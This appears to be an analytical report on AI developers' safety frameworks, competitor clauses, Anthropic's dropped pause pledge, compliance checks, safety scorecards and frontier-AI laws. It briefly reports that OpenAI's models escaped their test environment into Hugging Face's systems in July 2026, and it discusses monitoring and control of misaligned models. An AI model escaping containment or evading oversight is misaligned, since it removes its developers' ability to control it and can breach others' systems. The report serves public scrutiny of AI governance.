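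Anthropic arguably meets the first half of the first condition, given what it told investors in November about the models it expected to build. But that month the research group Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied. Anthropic may be ahead in automated research despite the tie on general benchmarks, but it can hardly claim clear evidence that OpenAI won't soon have such a model.

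On Anthropic's own findings, the one rule that would make it delay alone has apparently never applied. Amodei said that Anthropic had a lead of several months with its Mythos models in the spring, but at that time the company judged that it had not crossed the threshold. By the time it declared the threshold met, it had lost most of that lead. If the rule did apply, the delay could last only as long as the lead.

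The second duty depends on every relevant competitor, so one careless competitor cancels it. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. If he believes this, Anthropic is unlikely to have strong evidence that OpenAI can show its risks are contained.

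Only the third duty could plausibly require Anthropic to act today. Anthropic might have to match the monitoring OpenAI introduced in the summer, which it could presumably build at a similar cost. But outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's system is better than what Anthropic already has, and Anthropic promises only to try.

In December 2026, Anthropic still has to carry out its own plan for each threshold, but it has no clear duty to delay anything because of its competitors. It chose to postpone its next pre-training run for other reasons. Anthropic also admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation applies, and the appendix doesn't require it to publish its judgement on that question. A paragraph in each Risk Report would be enough to let outsiders dispute that judgement.

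### OpenAI's clause and others like it

OpenAI's framework has allowed it to lower its safeguards since April 2025. The clause covers a rival that develops or releases a model at OpenAI's High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements in that area if it meets four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
- It judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
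- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. But OpenAI attached better conditions than Anthropic had in 2024. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the danger and lobby for regulation, but not to stay safer than the rival it was responding to.

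If the rival has almost no safeguards, the last condition is a low bar, because OpenAI could meet it with only slightly better ones. The condition about overall risk is more restrictive, but OpenAI would assess that risk in a world where the rival's model already exists, which makes the extra risk from weakening its own safeguards look smaller. The clause also covers models that a rival uses only internally, although OpenAI's plain-language summary describes it as applying to a rival that "releases" a dangerous system. It would be difficult to rigorously confirm anything about a model used only internally.

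Another passage in the framework may matter more than the clause. When OpenAI's safety advisers judge whether any model's safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI attaches none of the four conditions to this ordinary judgement, so its advisers could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of a competitor without using the clause or telling anyone.

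In their ordinary assessments, Google and Meta also consider what rivals have released, so either company can loosen its restrictions after a rival's release without invoking a formal exception.

No developer is publicly known to have invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI would have to acknowledge using its clause, so its silence is some evidence that it hasn't. When it rated Astra Critical in September, it announced stronger safeguards. Anthropic also never announced using its 2024 exception. It rewrote the policy instead.

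The first test of OpenAI's clause may be GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that nearly matches Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If OpenAI found that GLM-5.3 met OpenAI's High or Critical level and had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's own, the situation would be roughly the one the clause describes. But OpenAI is still rewriting its framework, so the clause may change first.

### When marginal risk is a good argument

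These clauses rest on the argument from marginal risk, which is better for some dangers than for others.

It works best for misuse, because a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one capable model.

The argument that a release adds little risk once competitors have released similar models is much weaker for models that act against their developers' intentions, because each company's model is a separate chance for something to go wrong. Suppose five companies each run a model with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. The fifth company can truthfully say that it adds less than two percentage points, but so can each of the other four if it counts itself last.

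Even for misuse, the argument assumes that the rival's model will remain available and that the developer's own release won't push others to go faster. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis refers to risks "unavoidably" posed by other systems, which is a fair description of the risks from a model whose weights anyone can download. But the risks from a competitor's next model may be avoidable if the competitor is continuing only because Anthropic is, and a company making this argument has little reason to check whether that is the case.

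Anthropic's procedure partly addresses this. If the company relies on marginal risk when industry-wide risk is high, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and set out the benefits of continuing. It must also report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation, which is what remains of its 2024 promise to lobby the government. These requirements are sensible, but a company can meet all of them and still go ahead.

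### Broken promise or honest correction

The case that Anthropic broke a promise rests on what people reasonably believed, as well as on the policy's exact words. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast". Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Mowshowitz argues that this impression helped Anthropic recruit staff and win support from people worried about AI.

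Mowshowitz also sees a pattern. Many people had earlier understood that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, but it did, and they then heard that it had never strictly promised not to. He concludes that Anthropic now offers only statements of intent, and that people must decide how much they trust its leaders. Other companies may also be less willing to make sacrifices after watching the most safety-focused developer abandon its central promise.

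Defenders reply that the policy always allowed for revision and had contained an exception from the start. GovAI described three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which by its own reasoning would have let others take the lead. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception, which would have given it a reason to understate the risk its own models added. Or it could say openly that it would not keep the promise and offer more transparency instead. GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but came to prefer the third option, partly because they had always thought a pause unlikely.

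The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that a company should still answer for a broken promise. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to choose between the promise and a product. That position seems right. The exception in the text makes it hard to call the change a breach of contract, but the company let people rely on a stronger promise than it was prepared to keep.

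Later events give some support to the argument from honesty. Nine months after removing the pause, Anthropic declared that it had met its automated-research threshold. Under the old policy, a similar finding would probably have forced it to adopt far stronger security, pause or publicly use the exception, so it might have found reasons to delay declaring it. But the declaration came in a document for investors, and companies can face legal trouble for omitting important facts from such documents.

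Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The two-month delay Anthropic announced on 30 November is the first serious candidate for such a pause. It is rather short to settle whether he was wrong, especially while existing models remain on sale, but it is more than most critics predicted in the spring.

### The race to the top

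Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy more broadly as a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes this as showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that developers compete on safety. In game-theoretic terms, he wants to raise the payoff for being careful. Customers, recruits and governments would reward safer companies, and rivals would copy those companies to avoid losing out.

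The strategy requires Anthropic to stay at the frontier, since few competitors would imitate a company that had fallen behind. In October 2026 Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. They included the Mythos delay, the strict biology filters and refusing business from companies under Chinese control. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic's response to the backlash over a leaked draft of an AI safety bill. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled some of Calvin's points better.

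There is good evidence that companies copy each other. Eleven have followed Anthropic in publishing a framework, and some adopted similar filters against biological weapons. But they can copy weaker promises too. Anthropic widened its exception for competitors in October 2024, and OpenAI added one of its own six months later. That doesn't prove that OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic, but a company that leads by example has to expect others to follow when it weakens its commitments. GovAI feared this would happen after version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework.

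The strategy also favors the safeguards that slow a company down least. Competitors can adopt a filter or publish a report without falling behind. A long pause is much harder to copy, because the first company to pause may no longer be at the frontier when the others decide whether to follow. This may be why the race to the top has produced many documents and filters but no significant pauses until the second half of 2026.

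On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. It calls on people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power". The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and several founders of groups that campaign for a pause.

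The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls its coalition of signatories "rare", and they are an unusual mix. Guillaume Verdon, who became known online as Beff Jezos for arguing that AI should advance faster, signed alongside the founders of PauseAI. Some signatories have founded AI companies. They can agree that Anthropic's image is misleading without agreeing on what the company should do instead, and the statement doesn't propose anything.

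One of its charges is that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". That doesn't fairly describe the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. It fits the May 2025 change better, since few people read the change log of a security standard. The charge that Anthropic is racing is harder to dismiss. Amodei's strategy depends on competing at the frontier, so he can't claim that Anthropic stays out of the race, though he can argue that it races more safely than others would.

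Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the signatories, makes a more careful criticism in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He isn't sure what is right for someone who believes they can build a dangerous technology more safely than the competition. But he argues that anyone who takes on that task must also do everything possible "to change the circumstances" that seem to require it. He thinks Anthropic's leaders fail to meet this standard when they publicly evade the question of whether AI could kill everyone. The standard is fair to apply to Anthropic because the company itself says the problem is collective. If so, its efforts to get everyone to slow down matter at least as much as its own safeguards.

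### Calls to slow down together

In June 2026, Anthropic urged developers to agree on a way to slow or stop if AI began improving itself faster than society could cope, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The plan would need several well-funded labs to take part, rules for starting and ending a pause, and someone to oversee it. Anthropic offered to convene discussions but proposed no limits on its own work, and no competitor had agreed to join. Anthropic released Fable 5 the same month.

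The calls grew more ambitious in July. Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan for the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown. Companies in several countries would develop superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one. Later that month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared an explosion in machine intelligence to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Another OpenAI researcher, Alex Zhao, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, as in the Manhattan Project. Axios noted that enormous economic and geopolitical interests work against a slowdown.

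By September, the companies' leaders were saying similar things. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had agreed on shared safety standards. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that the industry had to slow down so that safety work could catch up. This went well beyond the race to the top, in which he had mainly asked companies to compete on safety. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

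Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse but doubts that AI companies should police themselves. He points out that when Amodei called for the race to slow down, Amodei's company was winning it and preparing to sell shares. A leader benefits from a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position. But the leader would also give something up by slowing down, and the same proposal would look much more self-serving from a company that was losing.

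How much these statements help depends on which version of the game the companies are playing. If continuing alone yields 3, each company wants to pause as long as the others do, so an honest announcement can raise everyone's confidence above the two-thirds mark. If it yields 5, a company gains whenever its rivals believe it will pause and stop work themselves, whether or not it intends to pause, so its announcement is worth very little without proof. In October OpenAI proposed combining collective action by the labs with government measures to change their incentives and help monitor them, which would make sense in either version. It promised detailed proposals for pacing "soon".

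## Checking from outside whether a developer kept its commitments

A promise to pause or to test a model can reassure rivals only if they can tell whether the developer kept it. Much of the evidence is public, and anyone can compare a developer's framework with what the developer published when it released a model in a few hours. This is a good way to find late or missing documents, but it reveals failures inside the company only when the company reports them.

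### A procedure for one release

1. Find the version of the framework in force on the day of the release, and save a copy.
2. List the duties in that version and what triggers each one. Some start with a release, some with a date on the calendar, and some only when the company reaches a particular finding.
3. For each duty, look for the document that should show the company met it. This is usually the system card or, at Anthropic, the Risk Report.
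4. Compare the dates, using the first published version of each document.
5. Sort whatever doesn't match. If the company missed a duty written in plain terms, it committed a breach. If the wording left the matter to the company, it made a permitted judgement, even if the judgement was poor. If the company changed the rule beforehand, it made an amendment, and the interesting question is how long beforehand.

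People argue most about the last step, because the same episode can count as both a breach and an amendment. Anthropic breached its commitment by finishing a round of tests three days late, then amended the commitment by lengthening the interval between tests to six months.

Saving copies matters because companies edit these documents. Anthropic keeps a changelog of edits to the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 since their release. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of its review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. Someone who read only the final texts could conclude that METR had criticised a passage the report never contained.

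### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 against version 3.4

Anthropic released the two models, which share the same weights, on 9 November 2026. The first step takes a minute because Anthropic lists every version of its policy with its effective date and a marked-up comparison with the previous version. Version 3.4 had been in effect since 8 July.

When Anthropic releases a model, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires it to publish an analysis of the model's risks if it determines that the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic doesn't define "significantly". For Claude Fable 5.2, the natural comparison is with Fable 5.1, released ten weeks earlier. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists a score of 49.1% for the new model on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, against 32.4% for Fable 5.1, and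 41.3% against 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses paid freelance projects.

Those gains look significant, but Anthropic met the duty whether or not it applied. Anthropic dated the system card 9 November, the day of the release, and Mowshowitz's guide to its contents lists sections on biological threats, automated research and changes in the risk from misalignment.

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and releasing a new model doesn't bring the date forward. The requirement took effect on 24 February 2026. The second report came out 171 days later, on 14 August, which was on time, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) covered it that day. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2, the August report was 87 days old and the next was not due until 14 February 2027.

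Each report must also describe the company's models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. The August report met this rule because it describes them as of 15 July, exactly 30 days before it was published. Anthropic had introduced the 30-day allowance in version 3.4, only a week before 15 July. It said the allowance would spare it from adding very recent changes at short notice. The amendment was reasonable and announced in advance, but a checker who used version 3.3 by mistake would get the wrong answer. By the November release, the information in the report was nearly four months old, so the system card needed its own update.

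| Duty in version 3.4 | What the public record shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse the risks of a significantly more capable model on release | System card dated the day of the release | Met |
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Report on 14 August; next due by 14 February 2027 | Met so far |
| Cover the position no more than 30 days before publication | Position on 15 July, published on 14 August | Met, to the day |
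| Analyse a much riskier internal model within 30 days of determining that it is one | No date for such a determination | Outsiders can't check |
| Get a full outside review if a heavily redacted report covers a model past the automated-research threshold | Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 below the threshold, with uncertainty | Permitted judgement |
| Publish each new policy by the day it takes effect, with a record of changes | Dated versions, comparisons and a changelog | Apparently met; proof needs an archived copy |
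| Disclose every redaction in the public Risk Report | Readers can see the marked ones | Partly checkable |
| Share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees | Nothing | Only staff can check |

### Two hard cases in the same release

The fourth row of the table is the hardest to check. METR had recorded its observations of Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, 47 days before the release. If by then Anthropic was using the model internally and had determined that it posed significantly more risk than earlier models, the 30 days ran out before the system card appeared. But METR's access doesn't prove internal use, and the 30 days run from the company's own determination, which Anthropic may never have made for this model. An outsider can't tell whether there was a breach without the date of any such determination, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish it.

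The other hard case is Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the automated-research threshold. Mowshowitz objects that METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He may be right about the evidence, but Anthropic must get an outside review only if it itself concludes that a model crosses the threshold, so its commitments allow this judgement.

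Zinner compared successive drafts of the share prospectus and found that Anthropic had deleted a sentence stating that it had designated none of its current models as exceeding the threshold. The sentence is missing from the 10 November version, in which Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The deletion is hard to interpret because, in the system card published a day earlier, Anthropic rejected that designation for its newest model.

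Anthropic's own news list, *Announcements*, had entries for the new models on 9 November and the start of the share-sale roadshow on 10 November, but none for the threshold. The omission looks bad but doesn't breach Anthropic's policy, which requires it to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it has crossed a threshold. The next report isn't due until February. Anthropic did at least write in the system card that it would "publish more soon" on the trend.

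If the November determination concerned a significantly riskier model already in internal use, Anthropic would have to publish an analysis of that model by 10 December. The wording about future models suggests that the determination didn't concern a model already in use.

### What users and reviewers can see

Anthropic's promise about the robustness of its weapons filters is hard to check from outside. Users can see that some filters exist, because Fable 5.2 passes flagged questions about biology to an older model, Opus 5, and flagged questions about cybersecurity to Opus 4.8. Measuring how robust the filters are requires specialists with permission to send prompts that would get an ordinary customer banned.

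Even that would have missed the gap in filtering for Anthropic's contractors, because the filters worked for customers throughout. Anthropic disclosed the gap about four months after it closed. Under version 3.4, the company must either keep its practices in line with its latest Risk Report or report noteworthy departures from it, generally in the next one. Disclosing the gap met this requirement, so a checklist of duties would record it as met even though the safeguard had failed for most of a year.

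Reviewers with access to the private report can see more, but Anthropic largely sets the terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For its review of the section on automated research, METR had much more data and somewhat better terms. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether its own findings depended on the removed information.

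Neither arrangement is as strong as the full outside review in version 3.4, which lets reviewers publish anything except confidential information. thezvi noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request such a review, had not requested one for the August report, and suggested that it do so next time. The reviews that did take place appeared 67 and 83 days after the report, too late to inform anyone reading about the risks in August.

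### Late and missing system cards in 2025

In 2025, three companies released prominent models without the usual safety document. These cases show how a company can explain away an omission.

| Model | Released | Safety document | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as an experimental version | Model card on 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025, to software developers | No system card; some test results in May 2025 | No card |
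| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card on 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

Google told the news site TechCrunch that it considered the March version experimental and would publish the card when it made the model generally available. By that standard the card was early, because the model became generally available in June. But within days of the launch, Google had opened the experimental version to users of its free Gemini app. A model that anyone can use poses much the same risks whatever the company calls it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping those commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

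An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate system card because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI had a fair point, because its reasoning models were more capable in most respects. However, the company had presented GPT-4.1 as a large improvement for programmers, and nobody outside OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT a month later, it published a web page of safety test results, including some for GPT-4.1.

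xAI's case is the hardest to excuse. Its newest and most capable model went on sale with nothing published about dangerous capabilities. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, wrote that it had tested for them, but the results stayed private until the card appeared six weeks later. xAI had already missed a deadline of its own. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. It took six.

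Under the procedure above, xAI's missed deadline is a clear breach, while Google and OpenAI could both claim that they were allowed to interpret a word as they did. Developers can avoid such disputes by promising a document whenever people outside the company get access to a model, even an experimental or lesser one.

The companies have since published their safety documents more promptly. Google published its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026, the day it made the model widely available. OpenAI produced a long system card for Astra. xAI published a card with Grok 4.1 in November 2025, and it is unusually easy to check against the company's commitment. xAI had set itself a limit of 50% for lying on the MASK test, and it reported a rate of 49% for the model's reasoning mode. Most of the disputes in 2026 have been about what the documents contain, which is an improvement over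 disputes about missing documents.

### Scorecards and compliance studies

Several groups have done this kind of check on many companies at once. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. For the December 2025 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 35 indicators from public material and a survey of the companies, and eight independent experts then graded eight companies.

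| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Meta, DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba | D− |

No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The institute has a strong view on that subject, and experts who are less worried might have given higher grades. The ranking of the companies is probably more reliable than the grades.

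SaferAI, a French nonprofit, looks more narrowly at risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve published frameworks between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%, far above any current framework but still well short of what they expect of a dangerous industry. Hardly any company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept.

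METR compared the same frameworks without grading them, so it did not have to decide how to weigh one element against another. It also counted twelve frameworks from twenty signatories, which is the simplest measure of compliance with the Seoul commitments.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed rubric based on eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. On securing model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

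A zero in that study means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security and a policy of never discussing it would score the same as one with no security. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but the researchers argue that companies that make public promises should disclose how they keep them, in a form others can verify. That seems fair, as long as readers treat the scores as measures of disclosure.

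Scores for written policy also don't show what happens in practice. SaferAI can tell when a company weakens its text, and it lowered Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 after the October 2024 revision. But no reader of a framework could have known about the contractor filters, or that OpenAI's test environment would fail to contain its models in July 2026. A high score shows that a company has thought about a risk and written something specific enough to check. A low score is more informative, because a company with careful procedures for stopping development would probably mention them in its framework.

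These scores also describe only 2025 or earlier, and the leading companies have since revised their frameworks or begun to. The scores are therefore better evidence of how the companies compared last year than of what they promise now.

### Companies that grade themselves

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals that are not firm commitments. The company calls them "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress". For example, it reported completing one of them in October.

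In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding weaknesses in its weapons filters by 1 January 2027. The method had to match or beat the combined findings of the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting flaws. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. According to Anthropic, it compared an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September. It declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early.

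This is better than most corporate targets because Anthropic named the rival to beat and the date before it started. But Anthropic also set the goal, built the system, ran the comparison and judged the result. The original goal covered filters for both chemical and biological weapons, while the bounties in the comparison tested the biological ones. That difference may not matter much, but an outside evaluator would have asked about it.

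Anthropic keeps old goals in a public archive when it completes or substantially changes them, so outsiders can see whether it lowers a target after missing it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the October roadmap added a plan for a policy framework on how fast AI development should go. Anyone can check whether the framework appears by January 15. The framework will be more useful if it comes before Anthropic restarts pre-training, which the company has also planned for January.

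In its annual Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) grades its progress in five broad areas, including making AI safety a universal practice backed by law. Its president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the foreword that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The report closes with commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of Anthropic's own structure. Anthropic's August Risk Report also includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of the risks from Claude.

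About once a year, Anthropic has to commission a third party to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review gets the least attention of any form of self-checking, but it may be the most useful. The reviewer doesn't judge whether the models are safe, but one with access to internal records could answer questions that outsiders can't, such as when Anthropic determined that an internal model was riskier or whether 200 employees received the full report. Anthropic hasn't promised to publish the result, though a page naming the reviewer and listing any breaches would take very little effort.

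### What departing staff add

Employees who leave a developer sometimes disclose information about its commitments that outsiders couldn't get. In July 2023, for example, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on how to control highly capable AI, but nobody outside the company could check whether the team received it. In May 2024, the team's leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. One leader, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

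That account was valuable because it concerned a specific, numerical promise. Most departing staff make broader charges. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Such a warning from a former employee deserves to be taken seriously, but it doesn't identify a commitment that either company broke. People who resign are also likely to be more critical than colleagues who stay, and some go to competitors, as Leike did when he joined Anthropic.

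Silence from former staff is weak evidence that a company behaved well, because the company can give them a financial reason to keep quiet. *Vox* reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the terms.

Anthropic now promises not to impose such agreements in a way that would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company must investigate these reports and give its board quarterly updates. If it confirms a breach that creates a real safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public.

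Anthropic also relies on employees to object if the public version of a Risk Report leaves out something important. In July it reduced the number who can do this, citing its rapid growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. All staff with ordinary clearance used to receive the full text, but now the company has to show it to at least 200 people. Everyone else with that clearance gets a version with a few redactions and has to trust those colleagues about the redacted parts.

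## What laws and government agreements add

Since 1 January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to seek fines from large developers that break their own safety frameworks, whereas an outsider who catches a violation can only embarrass the company. State law requires these developers to publish a framework, follow it and tell the truth about it, but doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be. New York, Illinois and the European Union have since adopted or begun enforcing similar rules.

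### How a published promise becomes enforceable

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must explain in their frameworks how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards they apply, how they protect model weights and how they manage risks from internal use. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

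Suppose a company's framework rules out releasing any model that fails more than 5% of certain weapons tests, and the company releases one that fails 10%. If the limit were only a voluntary pledge, critics could complain, but nothing more would have to happen. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million because the company failed to comply with its own framework. If the company also announced that the model had passed, it may have broken the law's separate ban on materially false or misleading statements, which exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

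The company could have avoided the first penalty by raising the limit to 10% beforehand. SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks if they publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days of a material change. The company could also have promised only to keep risk "acceptable", which would give a court little to measure its conduct against. The law therefore makes precise promises more valuable to the public, but also riskier for the company.

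SB 53 does more to limit secrecy. A large developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and normally sends the state a quarterly summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public doesn't see those summaries, but a state official can learn from them about a dangerous model that the company has not released or announced. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Employees who report catastrophic risks have legal protection from retaliation.

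Most categories in the definition of a critical incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, so the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems may not have qualified. OpenAI itself has asked for a wider duty. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote for the company that a developer should have to notify any organisation whose security its models break through during development or testing, if the models reach protected systems or confidential information.

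The maximum fine of $1 million won't deter the largest developers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in one funding round, which is 30,000 times the maximum fine. A lawsuit could still harm them, because the state could demand internal records and question executives under oath. The extent of the harm will depend on how actively California uses the law. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

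### New York, Illinois and Europe

| Law | Applies from | Notable duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Report incidents within 15 days; send the state summaries of internal risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Register with the state; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's; annual independent audits from 2028 |
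| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Give regulators the full framework and a risk report on each model |

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's SB 53. It would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53. New York kept its shorter reporting deadline and can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers, a trade news site, reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration.

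Illinois's audit requirement is the most useful addition. The state's law, signed in July 2026, is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor working inside the company could find failures that readers of public documents miss, such as a filter that was off for some users. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review of its own procedures, but it does so voluntarily and could stop.

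The European rules have much larger penalties. The AI Act puts binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

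Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer gives the EU's AI Office its framework and, for each model, a report on the risks. It has to bring in outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed or it can't find anyone qualified. It has between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. It also promises not to continue developing, selling or using a model unless it judges the remaining risk acceptable. This is the closest that any of these four sets of rules comes to a duty to stop, although the developer again defines "acceptable".

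Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The EU can therefore impose the most serious legal penalties that American companies face for unsafe frontier models.

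### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to meet these legal requirements. It is both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of a fuller document that the EU Code requires. OpenAI kept its older Preparedness Framework separate and said that it includes internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
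|---|---|---|
| Harm it addresses | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Dangers with defined levels | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control; an exploratory approach to manipulation |
| A model with the most dangerous abilities | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No automatic halt at the top tier |
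| A rival with weaker safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own, under four conditions | No such clause |

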